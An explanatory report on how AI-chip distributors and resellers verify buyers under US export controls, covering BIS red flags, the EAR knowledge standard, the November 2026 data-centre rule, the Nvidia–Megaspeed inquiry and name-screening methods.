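# Know-your-customer checks and enhanced due diligence for resellers of AI hardware

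## How AI chips reach buyers through distributors and resellers

The United States restricts who may receive the most powerful AI chips, and it relies on the companies that sell them for much of the work of keeping them from prohibited buyers. These companies carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a buyer is and how risky the sale would be. They investigate the riskiest sales more thoroughly, a step called enhanced due diligence. An AI chip here means a high-performance processor covered by US export controls, such as Nvidia's H100. Buyers usually get the chip inside a server, often from a company several sales removed from the chip's designer, so the designer may never learn the buyer's name.

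### Which chips the United States controls

US export controls on AI chips began in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the main classes of controlled goods are 3A090, which includes advanced chips, and 4A090, which includes computers that contain them. A seller needs a licence to send goods in either class to China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to supply them to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries. BIS justifies the controls on military grounds, arguing in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that large amounts of computing power can train AI models that help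 to develop weapons or run cyber-espionage.

How strict the control is depends on the chip. Washington bars exports to China of Blackwell and Rubin, Nvidia's most advanced products, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The H200, a less powerful chip, has had different treatment since President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would allow its sale to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The law firm Pillsbury traces the rule of 15 January 2026 to that announcement. Before it, BIS started from a presumption that it would refuse a licence for such a sale; now it decides case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches conditions:

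- The chip must fall below two ceilings, one on processing performance and one on memory bandwidth. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both do.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export.
- The company that receives the chips must run KYC checks of its own on anyone who will use them remotely.

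The concession covers only exports from the United States, so a reseller in a third country that wants to send H200s on to China still faces the presumption of refusal. In *For Compliance Teams*, the compliance adviser Kenyon (2026) repeats press reports that BIS approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Approval does not guarantee delivery. China Money Network reports that the US conditions have complicated shipments and that Beijing is hesitant to buy.

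Sales to Southeast Asia were much freer until recently. In practice, a company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent could buy AI chips without any licence. On 19 November 2026 BIS began to require one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled item to a buyer, place or use that the law forbids. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files reports. The same rule reaches chips that never go near China. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, wherever it stands, will supply a large volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers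 it handles. An H200 rates at roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach it. (The text of the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".)

### From designer to end user

AI chips start with a designer, usually Nvidia, whose main American rival is AMD. Designers sell mostly to other businesses in the trade. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists its direct customers as equipment manufacturers, design manufacturers, system integrators and distributors. The first three build chips into computers and are called "server makers" here. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE as server makers.

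A distributor buys hardware in bulk, holds stock and supplies resellers. The few major distributors include TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Resellers are far more numerous and often small and local. They buy chips or servers and sell them to end users, the organisations that will operate them. An end user might be a cloud company that rents out computing, a university, a bank or a start-up.

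Avellar and Grunewald's account of Nvidia's sales channels yields four routes to an end user:

1. The end user buys directly from the designer.
2. The end user buys from a server maker.
3. The end user buys from a distributor. This is rare, because distributors typically work through resellers.
4. The end user buys from a reseller, which has bought from a distributor.

Server makers probably handle the most chips. They account for most of the types of direct customer listed in Nvidia's filing, and the cloud companies that use the most AI hardware need someone to build it into servers. This is an inference from who the customers are, and the shares may well differ by country.

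It is hard to tell which route carries the most diversion. In the usual pattern, a company outside China, often in Southeast Asia, orders servers in its own name and declares that it will run them itself. After delivery, it ships them to China or passes them to someone who does. Investigators call it a front company if it was acting for a hidden buyer from the start.

Some of the largest known cases involve server makers. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*, summarises a Financial Times investigation of another supply chain. In March 2023 BIS added Inspur, a Chinese server maker, to its Entity List of organisations that may not receive specified items without a licence. BIS did not list Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres,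 which kept buying from Nvidia. In the year from December 2024, Aivres supplied goods with a declared value of $4.6 billion to Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. People familiar with the trade told the newspaper that many of the chips ended up in China. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed and its affiliates in 2025.

These cases partly reflect where investigators have looked. A chain worth billions of dollars leaves customs records and company filings. A small reseller's sale of a few servers leaves much less evidence, and Avellar and Grunewald think it infeasible to follow every chip's paper trail through a network that crosses so many borders. The largest documented diversion is therefore on the server-maker route, while the reseller route may have more undocumented diversion. On either route, a seller may receive an order from a company that neither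 owns the money nor will use the machine.

### How an invoice can hide a destination

A customer's billing address can reveal little about where its chips are shipped. Nvidia reported revenue of $130.5 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, cites Nvidia's filing for that year, in which customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of revenue, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent. The chart publisher Voronoi (2025) gives the same numbers and lists Singapore as Nvidia's second-largest market by billing address, behind the United States at $61.3 billion and ahead of Taiwan at $20.6 billion and China at $17.1 billion.

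Two percent of Nvidia's $130.5 billion revenue is $2.6 billion. Even if every product that Nvidia shipped to Singapore went to a customer with a Singapore invoice, at least $21 billion of the goods on those invoices went to other countries. The billing address was therefore the wrong destination for nearly nine-tenths of the value. The share may be higher, since TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reports that Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, put physical deliveries to Singapore at under 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

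None of this proves diversion. Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing, and Tan called that common practice among global companies. The figures also cover everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards. Most of the $21 billion may have gone to lawful data centres. But a diverted purchase can produce the same invoice as a lawful one, which makes sales hard to check.

Nvidia has since changed its method. In the *Segment Information* note in its fiscal 2026 accounts, it assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. The revenue figures therefore still don't show where the chips end up. Kenyon discusses a CBS News report on Chinese-owned California companies that buy Nvidia's chips as "preferred" or "elite" partners. Some of them then leased or sold the chips to companies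 in Southeast Asia, but Nvidia's sales to them count as American under the headquarters method.

### Why the checking falls on sellers

BIS can send officials to check whether exported goods are where the exporter declared they would be. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, it makes about 1,500 of these end-use checks a year across all controlled goods and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That officer covers four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as still struggling in July 2026 with a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal 2027, but they do not expect that to be enough.

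Grunewald estimates that inspectors would need to make about 70 visits a month for every million chips, with more frequent visits to larger sites, to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. At that rate, the 900,000 chips that BIS approved for China in half a year would require about 750 visits a year if all of them arrived. That is half of all the checks BIS now makes, including those on aircraft parts and machine tools, and it doesn't cover AI chips in any other country.

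Sellers, by contrast, see the order, correspond with the buyer, receive the payment and arrange the delivery in every sale. BIS officials see a sale beforehand only if it needs a licence, and then they rely heavily on what the applicant has told them. The new licence requirement for the five countries therefore adds a government review, but the seller's inquiries remain just as necessary. In the exempt sales, to buyers with a US parent, the seller may be the only one who checks ownership before the goods leave. BIS's November rule accordingly requires "robust due diligence" from chip exporters, including on direct and indirect ownership, and a seller can be held liable if it knew, or avoided finding out, that a buyer meant to divert the goods.

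Relying on sellers to check their buyers creates a conflict of interest, because sellers earn money from the sale. In an opinion article, Caro argues that Nvidia grew rich on a business model that never required it to know where its chips ended up. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were, regretfully, being smuggled, and spoke of "sources of leakages" along a vast supply chain. By then, published estimates of the smuggling ran to more than 100,000 chips for 2024 alone. Huang's change of view could as easily reflect new evidence as earlier reluctance to acknowledge the problem. Still, a system that relies on sellers to question buyers has to account for the time the checks take and the sales that sellers lose when a buyer fails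 them.

### What the checks consist of

Due diligence, the broadest of the terms, means investigating a transaction and the parties to it before the sale and sometimes after. KYC checks are the part that establishes who the customer is and how much risk they pose. Sellers reserve enhanced due diligence for higher-risk customers or orders. It involves deeper checks, such as tracing a company's owners, verifying its funds or visiting the site where the servers will run.

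Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia, registered eight months ago, asks a reseller for 40 AI servers. The KYC checks would cover the company's registration, directors and owners, and whether any of them appears on a government list. In wider due diligence, the reseller would ask whether a company of that age and size has a use for 40 servers, and whether the delivery address is a data centre or a freight warehouse. Because the company is so new and the order so large, the reseller would have good reason to go on to enhanced due diligence. It might then trace the company's ownership through a holding company in another country, ask a bank to confirm where the money came from, and send somebody to look at the building.

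According to Kenyon, most analysts only run a simple search of the sanctions and export lists and take a clean result as permission to proceed. Such a search finds a prohibited company that buys under its own name, but it would have cleared Aivres, because BIS had listed its parent company and not Aivres itself.

Avellar and Grunewald use the term "enhanced KYC checks" for something narrower than enhanced due diligence. In these checks, exporters would use specialised software to search corporate filings and other public records for hidden links to restricted companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective.

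The terms "know your customer" and "enhanced due diligence" come from banking. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions so that investigators could trace criminal money. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 required banks to verify the identity of new customers and to apply enhanced due diligence to the accounts that certain foreign banks hold with American ones. Those accounts worried legislators because the American bank handles payments for the foreign bank's customers, whom it has never met, much as a distributor supplies chips to a reseller whose customers it has never met.

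A bank can watch the payments going in and out of a customer's account for as long as it is open, and if something looks wrong it can freeze the money or close the account. A server reseller may get to check the buyer only once, and after delivery the buyer can move the machine the same day. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald treat enhanced KYC as a screen to apply before export and rule it out as a means of continuing surveillance.

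A server seller also has more to find out than a bank, which is concerned first with whose money it is holding. The seller has to know who the buyer is, where the server will go and what it will be used for there, and since November 2026 it has also had to consider who might rent time on it. A genuine company with respectable owners and clean money can pass every identity check and still resell its servers to China six months later.

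Checking customers is in one respect easier for a hardware seller than for a bank, because an AI server has a physical location that someone can visit. Each server has a serial number, and the largest systems weigh nearly two tonnes and need a building with enough power and cooling to run them. The seller can ask to see the building before shipping the server and to see the machine afterwards.

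## What the law requires a seller to find out

Much of a seller's liability under US export law depends on what it knew, and the EAR define knowledge broadly. The definition covers awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, as well as certainty. BIS may infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A reseller may therefore have known, in the legal sense, that the servers were going to China even if its customer never mentioned the country.

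### The knowledge standard

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, guidance attached to the EAR that dates from 1996, explains how a seller should act under this standard:

1. The seller looks for red flags, facts about a customer or an order that suggest diversion. BIS's example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.
2. If there are none, the seller may rely on what the customer has told it. It has no general duty to verify those statements unless some other part of the EAR expressly imposes one.
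3. If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire into the end use, the end user and the destination.
4. The seller then reconsiders everything it has learned. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead.
5. If they don't, the seller should either drop the sale or put the facts before BIS, for instance in a licence application, and wait. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it knew.

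BIS tells sellers not to "self-blind", meaning not to cut off information that would normally reach them, because the second step alone would reward a seller for learning as little as possible. An example of self-blinding is telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go. Such a policy gives no protection, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. BIS can also treat what an employee knows as the company's own knowledge. If a customer tells a sales representative that the racks are bound for Shenzhen, the company may be liable even if its compliance officer never heard about it.

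It is hard to distinguish a seller that failed to ask from one that avoided the answer. A reseller has obviously blinded itself if it removed the field for the end user's name from its order form after a customer gave an awkward answer, but this is not obvious for a two-person reseller whose form never included that field. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) calls decisions about how far to investigate a customer "inherently subjective".

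The right to rely on the customer is also narrower for AI chips than for most goods. BIS's list now has 29 red flags, including an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. BIS singles out advanced computing goods in this red flag because their suppliers would typically know who will use them. So when a reseller orders servers from a distributor without saying who will run them, that omission alone may oblige the distributor to inquire. Another red flag is a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. BIS has suspended a further red flag until 9 November 2026, under which a seller that knows of a listed owner must determine the size of that owner's stake.

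### Civil and criminal liability

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, provides for civil and criminal penalties. In a civil case, BIS can fine a company $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. It can also bar the company from exporting. BIS need not prove bad intent, so a seller that shipped without a required licence is liable even if it made an honest mistake. For some violations, such as going ahead with a sale knowing that the buyer will divert the goods, BIS does have to prove knowledge. In that example, it must show that the seller was at least aware of a high probability of diversion.

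To secure a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation.

Suppose a reseller ships 40 servers, at $300,000 each, to a Malaysian company and fails to discover that the company's ultimate parent is Chinese. The sale needed a licence, so BIS could seek a fine of up to $24 million, but a prosecutor would have no criminal case without more evidence. If emails showed that the reseller's manager knew about the parent and left it off the paperwork, the reseller could face both civil and criminal liability. Due diligence does not undo the civil violation when the reseller was unaware of the parent, but under BIS's penalty guidelines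 a sound compliance programme is a reason to reduce the fine.

### How US law reaches a foreign reseller

The EAR still apply to goods after they leave the United States. They cover exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country, which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user. They also cover chips that were never in the United States. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule brings them under the EAR because they are made with US technology. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept that rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing goods when it rewrote the controls in November 2026.

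A reseller in Kuala Lumpur with no American staff, owners or office therefore needs a BIS licence to sell an H100 server to a Chinese-owned company in the same city. BIS can fine the reseller or put it on the Entity List, which would cut it off from lawful supply, but these penalties may not do much to deter a small foreign firm.

BIS also suggests that sellers obtain a written promise from each customer to obey the EAR and to impose the same terms on its own customers. A reseller that signs learns that the law applies to it, but the original seller cannot tell from the promise whether the reseller kept it.

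### The guidance of May 2025

BIS's general list was written for everything from lasers to aircraft parts. On 13 May 2025, the agency published advice specific to AI chips, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It contains eleven red flags and seven due diligence actions, which the table sorts by the type of check they call for. The date October 2022 recurs in them because the chip controls began then.

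| Item | Content | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag 1 | Customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | Past purchases and contracts |
| Red flag 2 | Customer's purchases rose sharply after October 2022 | Past purchases and contracts |
| Red flag 3 | Customer gives only a home address, for more chips than one person would use | Site |
| Red flag 4 | Customer is barely visible online, or its website differs suspiciously between languages | Identity and ownership |
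| Red flag 5 | Installation address is unknown, or customer won't disclose where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Identity and ownership; site |
| Red flag 6 | Named recipient's business has little use for many AI chips, as with a freight forwarder or mail centre | Business and order |
| Red flag 7 | Customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US restricted list | Identity and ownership |
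| Red flag 8 | End user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Identity and ownership; site |
| Red flag 9 | Purchaser's address is in a country for which the chips need a licence | Identity and ownership |
| Red flag 10 | Data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space | Site |
| Red flag 11 | Cloud provider cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | Business and order |
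| Action 1 | Check when the customer was incorporated | Identity and ownership |
| Action 2 | Trace ownership for a parent or headquarters in China or another embargoed country | Identity and ownership |
| Action 3 | Compare the end user's business with the goods ordered | Business and order |
| Action 4 | Tell the customer, before dealing with it, which destinations require a licence | Past purchases and contracts |
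| Action 5 | Obtain an end-user certificate: a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what | Past purchases and contracts |
| Action 6 | Obtain the data centre's written confirmation that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers | Site |
| Action 7 | Assess whether a data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, and look harder at those that can | Site |

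None of the 18 items concerns where the money comes from. The older general list includes a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance, but BIS added nothing on payments for AI chips.

The first two red flags apply to many honest companies. The business of renting out AI chips has grown mostly since late 2022, so almost any young cloud company either had no such chips before then or has bought far more since. A seller that takes these flags literally has to inquire into most of its new customers. BIS seems to want that anyway, since it recommends the seven actions for new customers in general, even without a red flag, and especially for those outside a group of mostly allied countries. This is in tension with the older guidance, under which a seller that saw no red flags could take the customer's word.

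The May 2025 document is not a binding rule. A reseller does not break the law merely by never visiting a data centre, and BIS describes its more detailed questions as suggestions that need not replace procedures that already work. The document still matters as evidence. Hughes Hubbard warned within days that BIS was laying the groundwork for enforcement cases based on the "high probability" part of the knowledge definition. Now that BIS has told the industry that a customer's refusal to name its parent company is a red flag, a seller who ships despite such a refusal will struggle to argue that nothing looked wrong. BIS would still have to prove that the seller was aware of the risk or avoided learning about it, and the seller's best defence would be a record of the questions it asked and the answers it received.

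### What the November 2026 rule adds

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is binding, unlike guidance, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. BIS (2026) states that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule creates two licence requirements, and a seller's knowledge matters differently under each.

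The licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil depends on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to exports, re-exports and transfers within each country, so it covers a local reseller's stock as well as shipments from abroad. The requirement excludes buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, but a seller that wrongly accepts a buyer's claim to have a US parent has shipped without a licence, and having seen no red flag is not a defence in a civil case. The seller therefore has good reason to obtain proof of the parent company before shipping.

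The data-centre requirement applies anywhere in the world, but only if the seller knows that the data centre will supply companies from China or other embargoed countries with computing above the threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

An H100 rates the same as an H200 in these units. It performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, leaving aside a shortcut for data full of zeros that the measure does not count:

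1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

The threshold is therefore the same 760 or so chips, or about 95 eight-chip servers. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. Nvidia's B200 is rated at roughly 36,000, so about 330 are enough.

Before November, a seller had much less reason to care who rented the chips. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. A data centre in Johor could generally rent H100s to a company in Beijing that was not allowed to buy them. There were exceptions for uses involving weapons and military intelligence. In May 2025, BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train AI models for Chinese companies with such uses in mind.

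A reseller supplying a data centre now has to ask several further questions:

- Which companies will use the chips remotely, and where do they and their ultimate parents have their headquarters?
- How much computing will the embargoed-country customers receive in total? Morrison Foerster note that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as a single system.
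- Does the data centre already serve such customers above the threshold? If it did so before the rule came out, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.
- If the buyer is in one of the five countries and claims the American exclusion, what proves it?

The earlier order for 40 servers comes to 320 H100s, or about 5.1 million units, well under the threshold. But if the cloud company already rents 450 H100s to Chinese customers from a linked building and plans to offer them the new ones as well, the total is about 12.2 million and the sale needs a licence wherever the building is. The reseller can't work this out from the order, because only the cloud company has the list of tenants.

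The rule still applies when a foreign server maker puts American chips into its own machines. The EAR often exempt foreign goods with a small enough share of American content, but Morrison Foerster report that this exemption is unavailable to anyone who knows of the prohibited use. The rule also covers a data centre that changes its customers after delivery. In that case, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer has to obtain the licence. The original seller is responsible for what it knew at the time of the sale, so the buyer's plans are worth recording then.

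Finally, the rule requires due diligence on ownership, which narrows the seller's right to rely on what a customer tells it. That right never applied where another provision of the EAR expressly required otherwise, and the rule now seems to be such a provision for ownership.

### Was Nvidia required to know?

The November rule came too late to settle an argument about earlier sales. In the first days of December 2026, Congress examined Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian affiliate had bought billions of dollars of servers from Aivres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that House lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive in private for more than 11 hours, two days before the Senate hearing of 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the senators he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips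 to any customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips there.

The law supports that defence. When there are no red flags, BIS guidance does not require a seller to "go behind" what its customer says. Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, so the companies that took Megaspeed's orders were often better placed to question it. At the time, a company in Malaysia without a Chinese parent needed no licence, and under BIS's published advice it could generally rent its chips remotely to Chinese firms. Morrison Foerster report that BIS now makes "contestable" assertions about the legality of some of those earlier arrangements. Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of Nvidia's fiercest critics, directed part of her complaint at the government. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*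 (Hendrix, 2026), she asks why it let Huang put national security at risk.

Geraghty (2026), in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, argues against Huang's defenders that the law requires companies to question potential customers, verify the answers and refuse suspicious sales. That duty is broader than the one in BIS's guidance, which ties it to red flags. But critics can make a narrower case that fits the guidance closely. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's lawyer, said the company's checks on Megaspeed had raised no red flags, even though Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear. Both facts closely resemble red flags that BIS lists. The general list includes "little or no business background", and the May 2025 list includes an ultimate parent that the seller cannot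 locate.

A red flag does not forbid a sale. New companies often have no revenue, and Nvidia may have received an explanation that a reasonable compliance officer would accept. Still, saying there were no red flags is a weaker defence than saying Nvidia saw red flags, asked about them, and got good answers, because the first suggests that the duty to inquire never arose. The critics have the stronger argument on this point, based on what has come out so far. Teter later backed a decision to stop selling to Megaspeed after compliance concerns, so what Nvidia learned between the first review and that decision matters a good deal.

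Government warnings could matter even more. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials told the company. If the letters named Megaspeed as a suspected diverter, Nvidia could hardly claim to have had nothing to investigate; otherwise, its account becomes more plausible. Senators also asked about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The relationship matters legally because BIS can count an employee's knowledge as the company's, presumably including the chief executive's. Jensen Huang denies having given her confidential information.

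*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia's products after Nvidia says it cut the company off. Other companies also sell Nvidia's chips, so the imports do not show that Nvidia broke its own ban. They do raise the question of what Nvidia told its server makers and distributors about a customer it no longer trusted.

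Attorney General Todd Blanche has said, "We don't have evidence that Nvidia is violating our criminal laws" (Faisal, 2026, *Blanche Says DOJ Has No Evidence Nvidia or Jensen Huang Broke Laws*). He said that investigators were pursuing the companies that buy the chips and pass them on, that the department had charged 17 people in 18 months, and that the department's position could change with new evidence. The chair of the House committee on China, however, called Nvidia's Jensen Huang not credible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). Blanche was speaking about crimes, which require wilfulness. Nvidia could still be liable in a civil case, where BIS would have to prove much less.

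### What Singapore and Malaysia require

A reseller in Southeast Asia must also obey local law, which sets a different test. The *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025*, issued by Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) on 14 July 2025, covers AI chips above performance limits that match the American ones. Anyone planning to export these chips from Malaysia, or to tranship or move them through it, must give the ministry 30 days' notice if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips will be used for a "restricted activity". If the authorities allow the shipment, the exporter then applies for a permit and attaches a re-export licence from the country of origin.

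The directive's knowledge test resembles BIS's, but it defines a restricted activity as one connected with weapons of mass destruction, or dealings with people engaged in such activity. A Malaysian reseller that exports servers to a Chinese online shop, with no reason to suspect a weapons programme, needs a US licence but does not have to notify the Malaysian government under the directive. The directive does not cover sales between two companies inside Malaysia. Since then, the pressure has moved to data centres. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies, including Megaspeed.

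Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act similarly requires a permit for listed goods, and for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that they are for weapons of mass destruction. The government has maintained that it need not enforce another country's unilateral controls. But in 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the machines would go. A reseller there can thus commit a crime by signing a false end-user certificate, even if Singapore would not have stopped the export. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the November rule.

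## Checking who the customer is and who owns it

A seller vetting a new customer usually goes through five steps:

1. Collect the customer's registration papers, its addresses and the names of its directors and owners.
2. Confirm those details with a company registry.
3. Screen every name and address against government lists.
4. Trace ownership up to the ultimate parent.
5. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

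Mistakes made early carry through to the end. A list search can't find an owner whose name never made it onto the form.

### Collecting and confirming the details

The company that pays for servers is often not the one that will run them, so the seller needs details of both. BIS suggests asking each customer for its full name, address, website, line of business and role in the transaction, plus a copy of its business licence if the customer is new. A customer that plans to resell should name the next buyer. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald would also collect the company's registration number, the size of each main shareholder's stake, and the names of its directors, senior executives, main shareholders and beneficial owners (the people or organisations that ultimately own or control it).

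Some resellers already ask for much of this. EMARQUE, which sells AI servers in Malaysia, has buyers fill in a pre-screening form before it will talk to them. Its *Enterprise AI Server Compliance Form* states that the sale requires verification of the end user, application, ownership structure and place of deployment, and that the company will not supply a system bound for another country. But a buyer who plans to divert the servers can falsely give Malaysia as the destination. The answers become useful when the seller compares them with something the buyer did not write.

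The seller can check the customer's details against a company registry, the government office that records which companies exist. In Singapore, anyone can buy an extract for a few dollars that gives a company's registration date, former names, registered address, directors and shareholders. Malaysia's registry sells a similar extract. The seller should order the extract directly from the registry, because a customer could alter a copy. It can then look for mismatches, such as a line of business that doesn't fit the order, or a phone number from a different country than the address, which is one of BIS's examples.

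A registry extract shows that a company exists in law, but the company may still have no staff, premises or customers. Registries mostly record what companies file and do little to check it. The registered address is often the office of an accountant or company secretary who serves hundreds of clients, which is legal.

### Matching names against government lists

BIS keeps four lists that a seller should search: the Entity List; the Denied Persons List, of people and companies that have lost their export privileges; the Unverified List, of foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm; and the Military End-User List. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps its own sanctions lists. Kenyon names six of those and doubts that most analysts search them all. The US government combines most of these lists in a free search tool, the Consolidated Screening List.

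Searching for exact names would miss a company that had dropped a hyphen. Screening software therefore looks for names that are close. One common measure, the Levenshtein distance, counts the single-letter changes (insertions, deletions and substitutions) needed to turn one name into another. The software can convert the count into a percentage:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name)

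The seller sets a threshold, say 85 percent, and reviews everything above it. The table applies the formula to three pairs of names. The two Shenzhen companies are invented.

| Name on the list | Name on the order | Changes | Similarity | Same party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen Baolin Technology | Shenzhen Baolan Technology | 1 | 96% | No |
| Chen | Tan | 3 | 25% | Possibly |
| Inspur | Langchao | 7 | 13% | Yes |

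At a threshold of 85 percent, the software flags the only pair that is certainly wrong and does not flag the other two. The Shenzhen pair scores high because most of its letters belong to "Shenzhen" and "Technology", words that thousands of companies share. Better programs give such words little weight. The score for "Baolin" and "Baolan" alone is 83 percent, just under the threshold.

Spelling distance does not help with the other two pairs, because their differences come from transliteration, the conversion of a name from one script to another. The surname 陈 is Chen in Mandarin, Chan in Cantonese and Tan in Hokkien, which many Chinese families in Singapore and Malaysia speak. Langchao is Inspur's Chinese name, 浪潮, spelled as it sounds in Mandarin. To match these pairs, the software needs a table of equivalent spellings and a list of each company's aliases, or it must compare the original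 Chinese characters.

Transliteration also causes false alarms. Chinese has many characters for each sound, so people with different names in Chinese can have the same name in Latin letters. A director called Li Wei will exactly match any Li Wei on a sanctions list, and the seller will need a date of birth or a passport number to tell them apart.

Screening software first has to standardise addresses, so that "Rd" equals "Road" and a Chinese address that starts with the province matches an English one that ends with it. Then it looks for a shared building, floor or unit. This can expose a front company that changed its name but kept its office, and BIS treats an address shared with a listed party as a red flag. In June 2024, BIS put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List in their own right because many shell companies had used them. But a match on a 40-storey office tower means very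 little, and a match on a company secretary's suite may mean only that two businesses hired the same firm.

### Why most flags are false alarms

If diversion is rare, most of the customers that even an accurate check flags will be honest. The following numbers are illustrative, not an estimate of how common diversion is.

Suppose a distributor receives 1,000 orders, of which 10 are diversions. Its check catches 80 percent of the diversions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other orders.

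- Diversions flagged: 80% × 10 = 8
- Honest orders flagged: 5% × 990 = 49.5
- Total flags: about 58

Only about 8 of the 58 flags, or one in seven, are actual diversions. The other two diversions are among the roughly 942 orders that the distributor clears.

In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are diversions, *s* the share of diversions that the check catches and *f* the share of honest orders that it wrongly flags, then:

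share of flags that are real = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. If only one order in 1,000 were a diversion, the same check would still produce about 51 flags, and on average fewer than one would be a real diversion. The rate might be far higher among orders from newly founded cloud companies in Malaysia, which is a good reason to concentrate the deeper checks on those orders.

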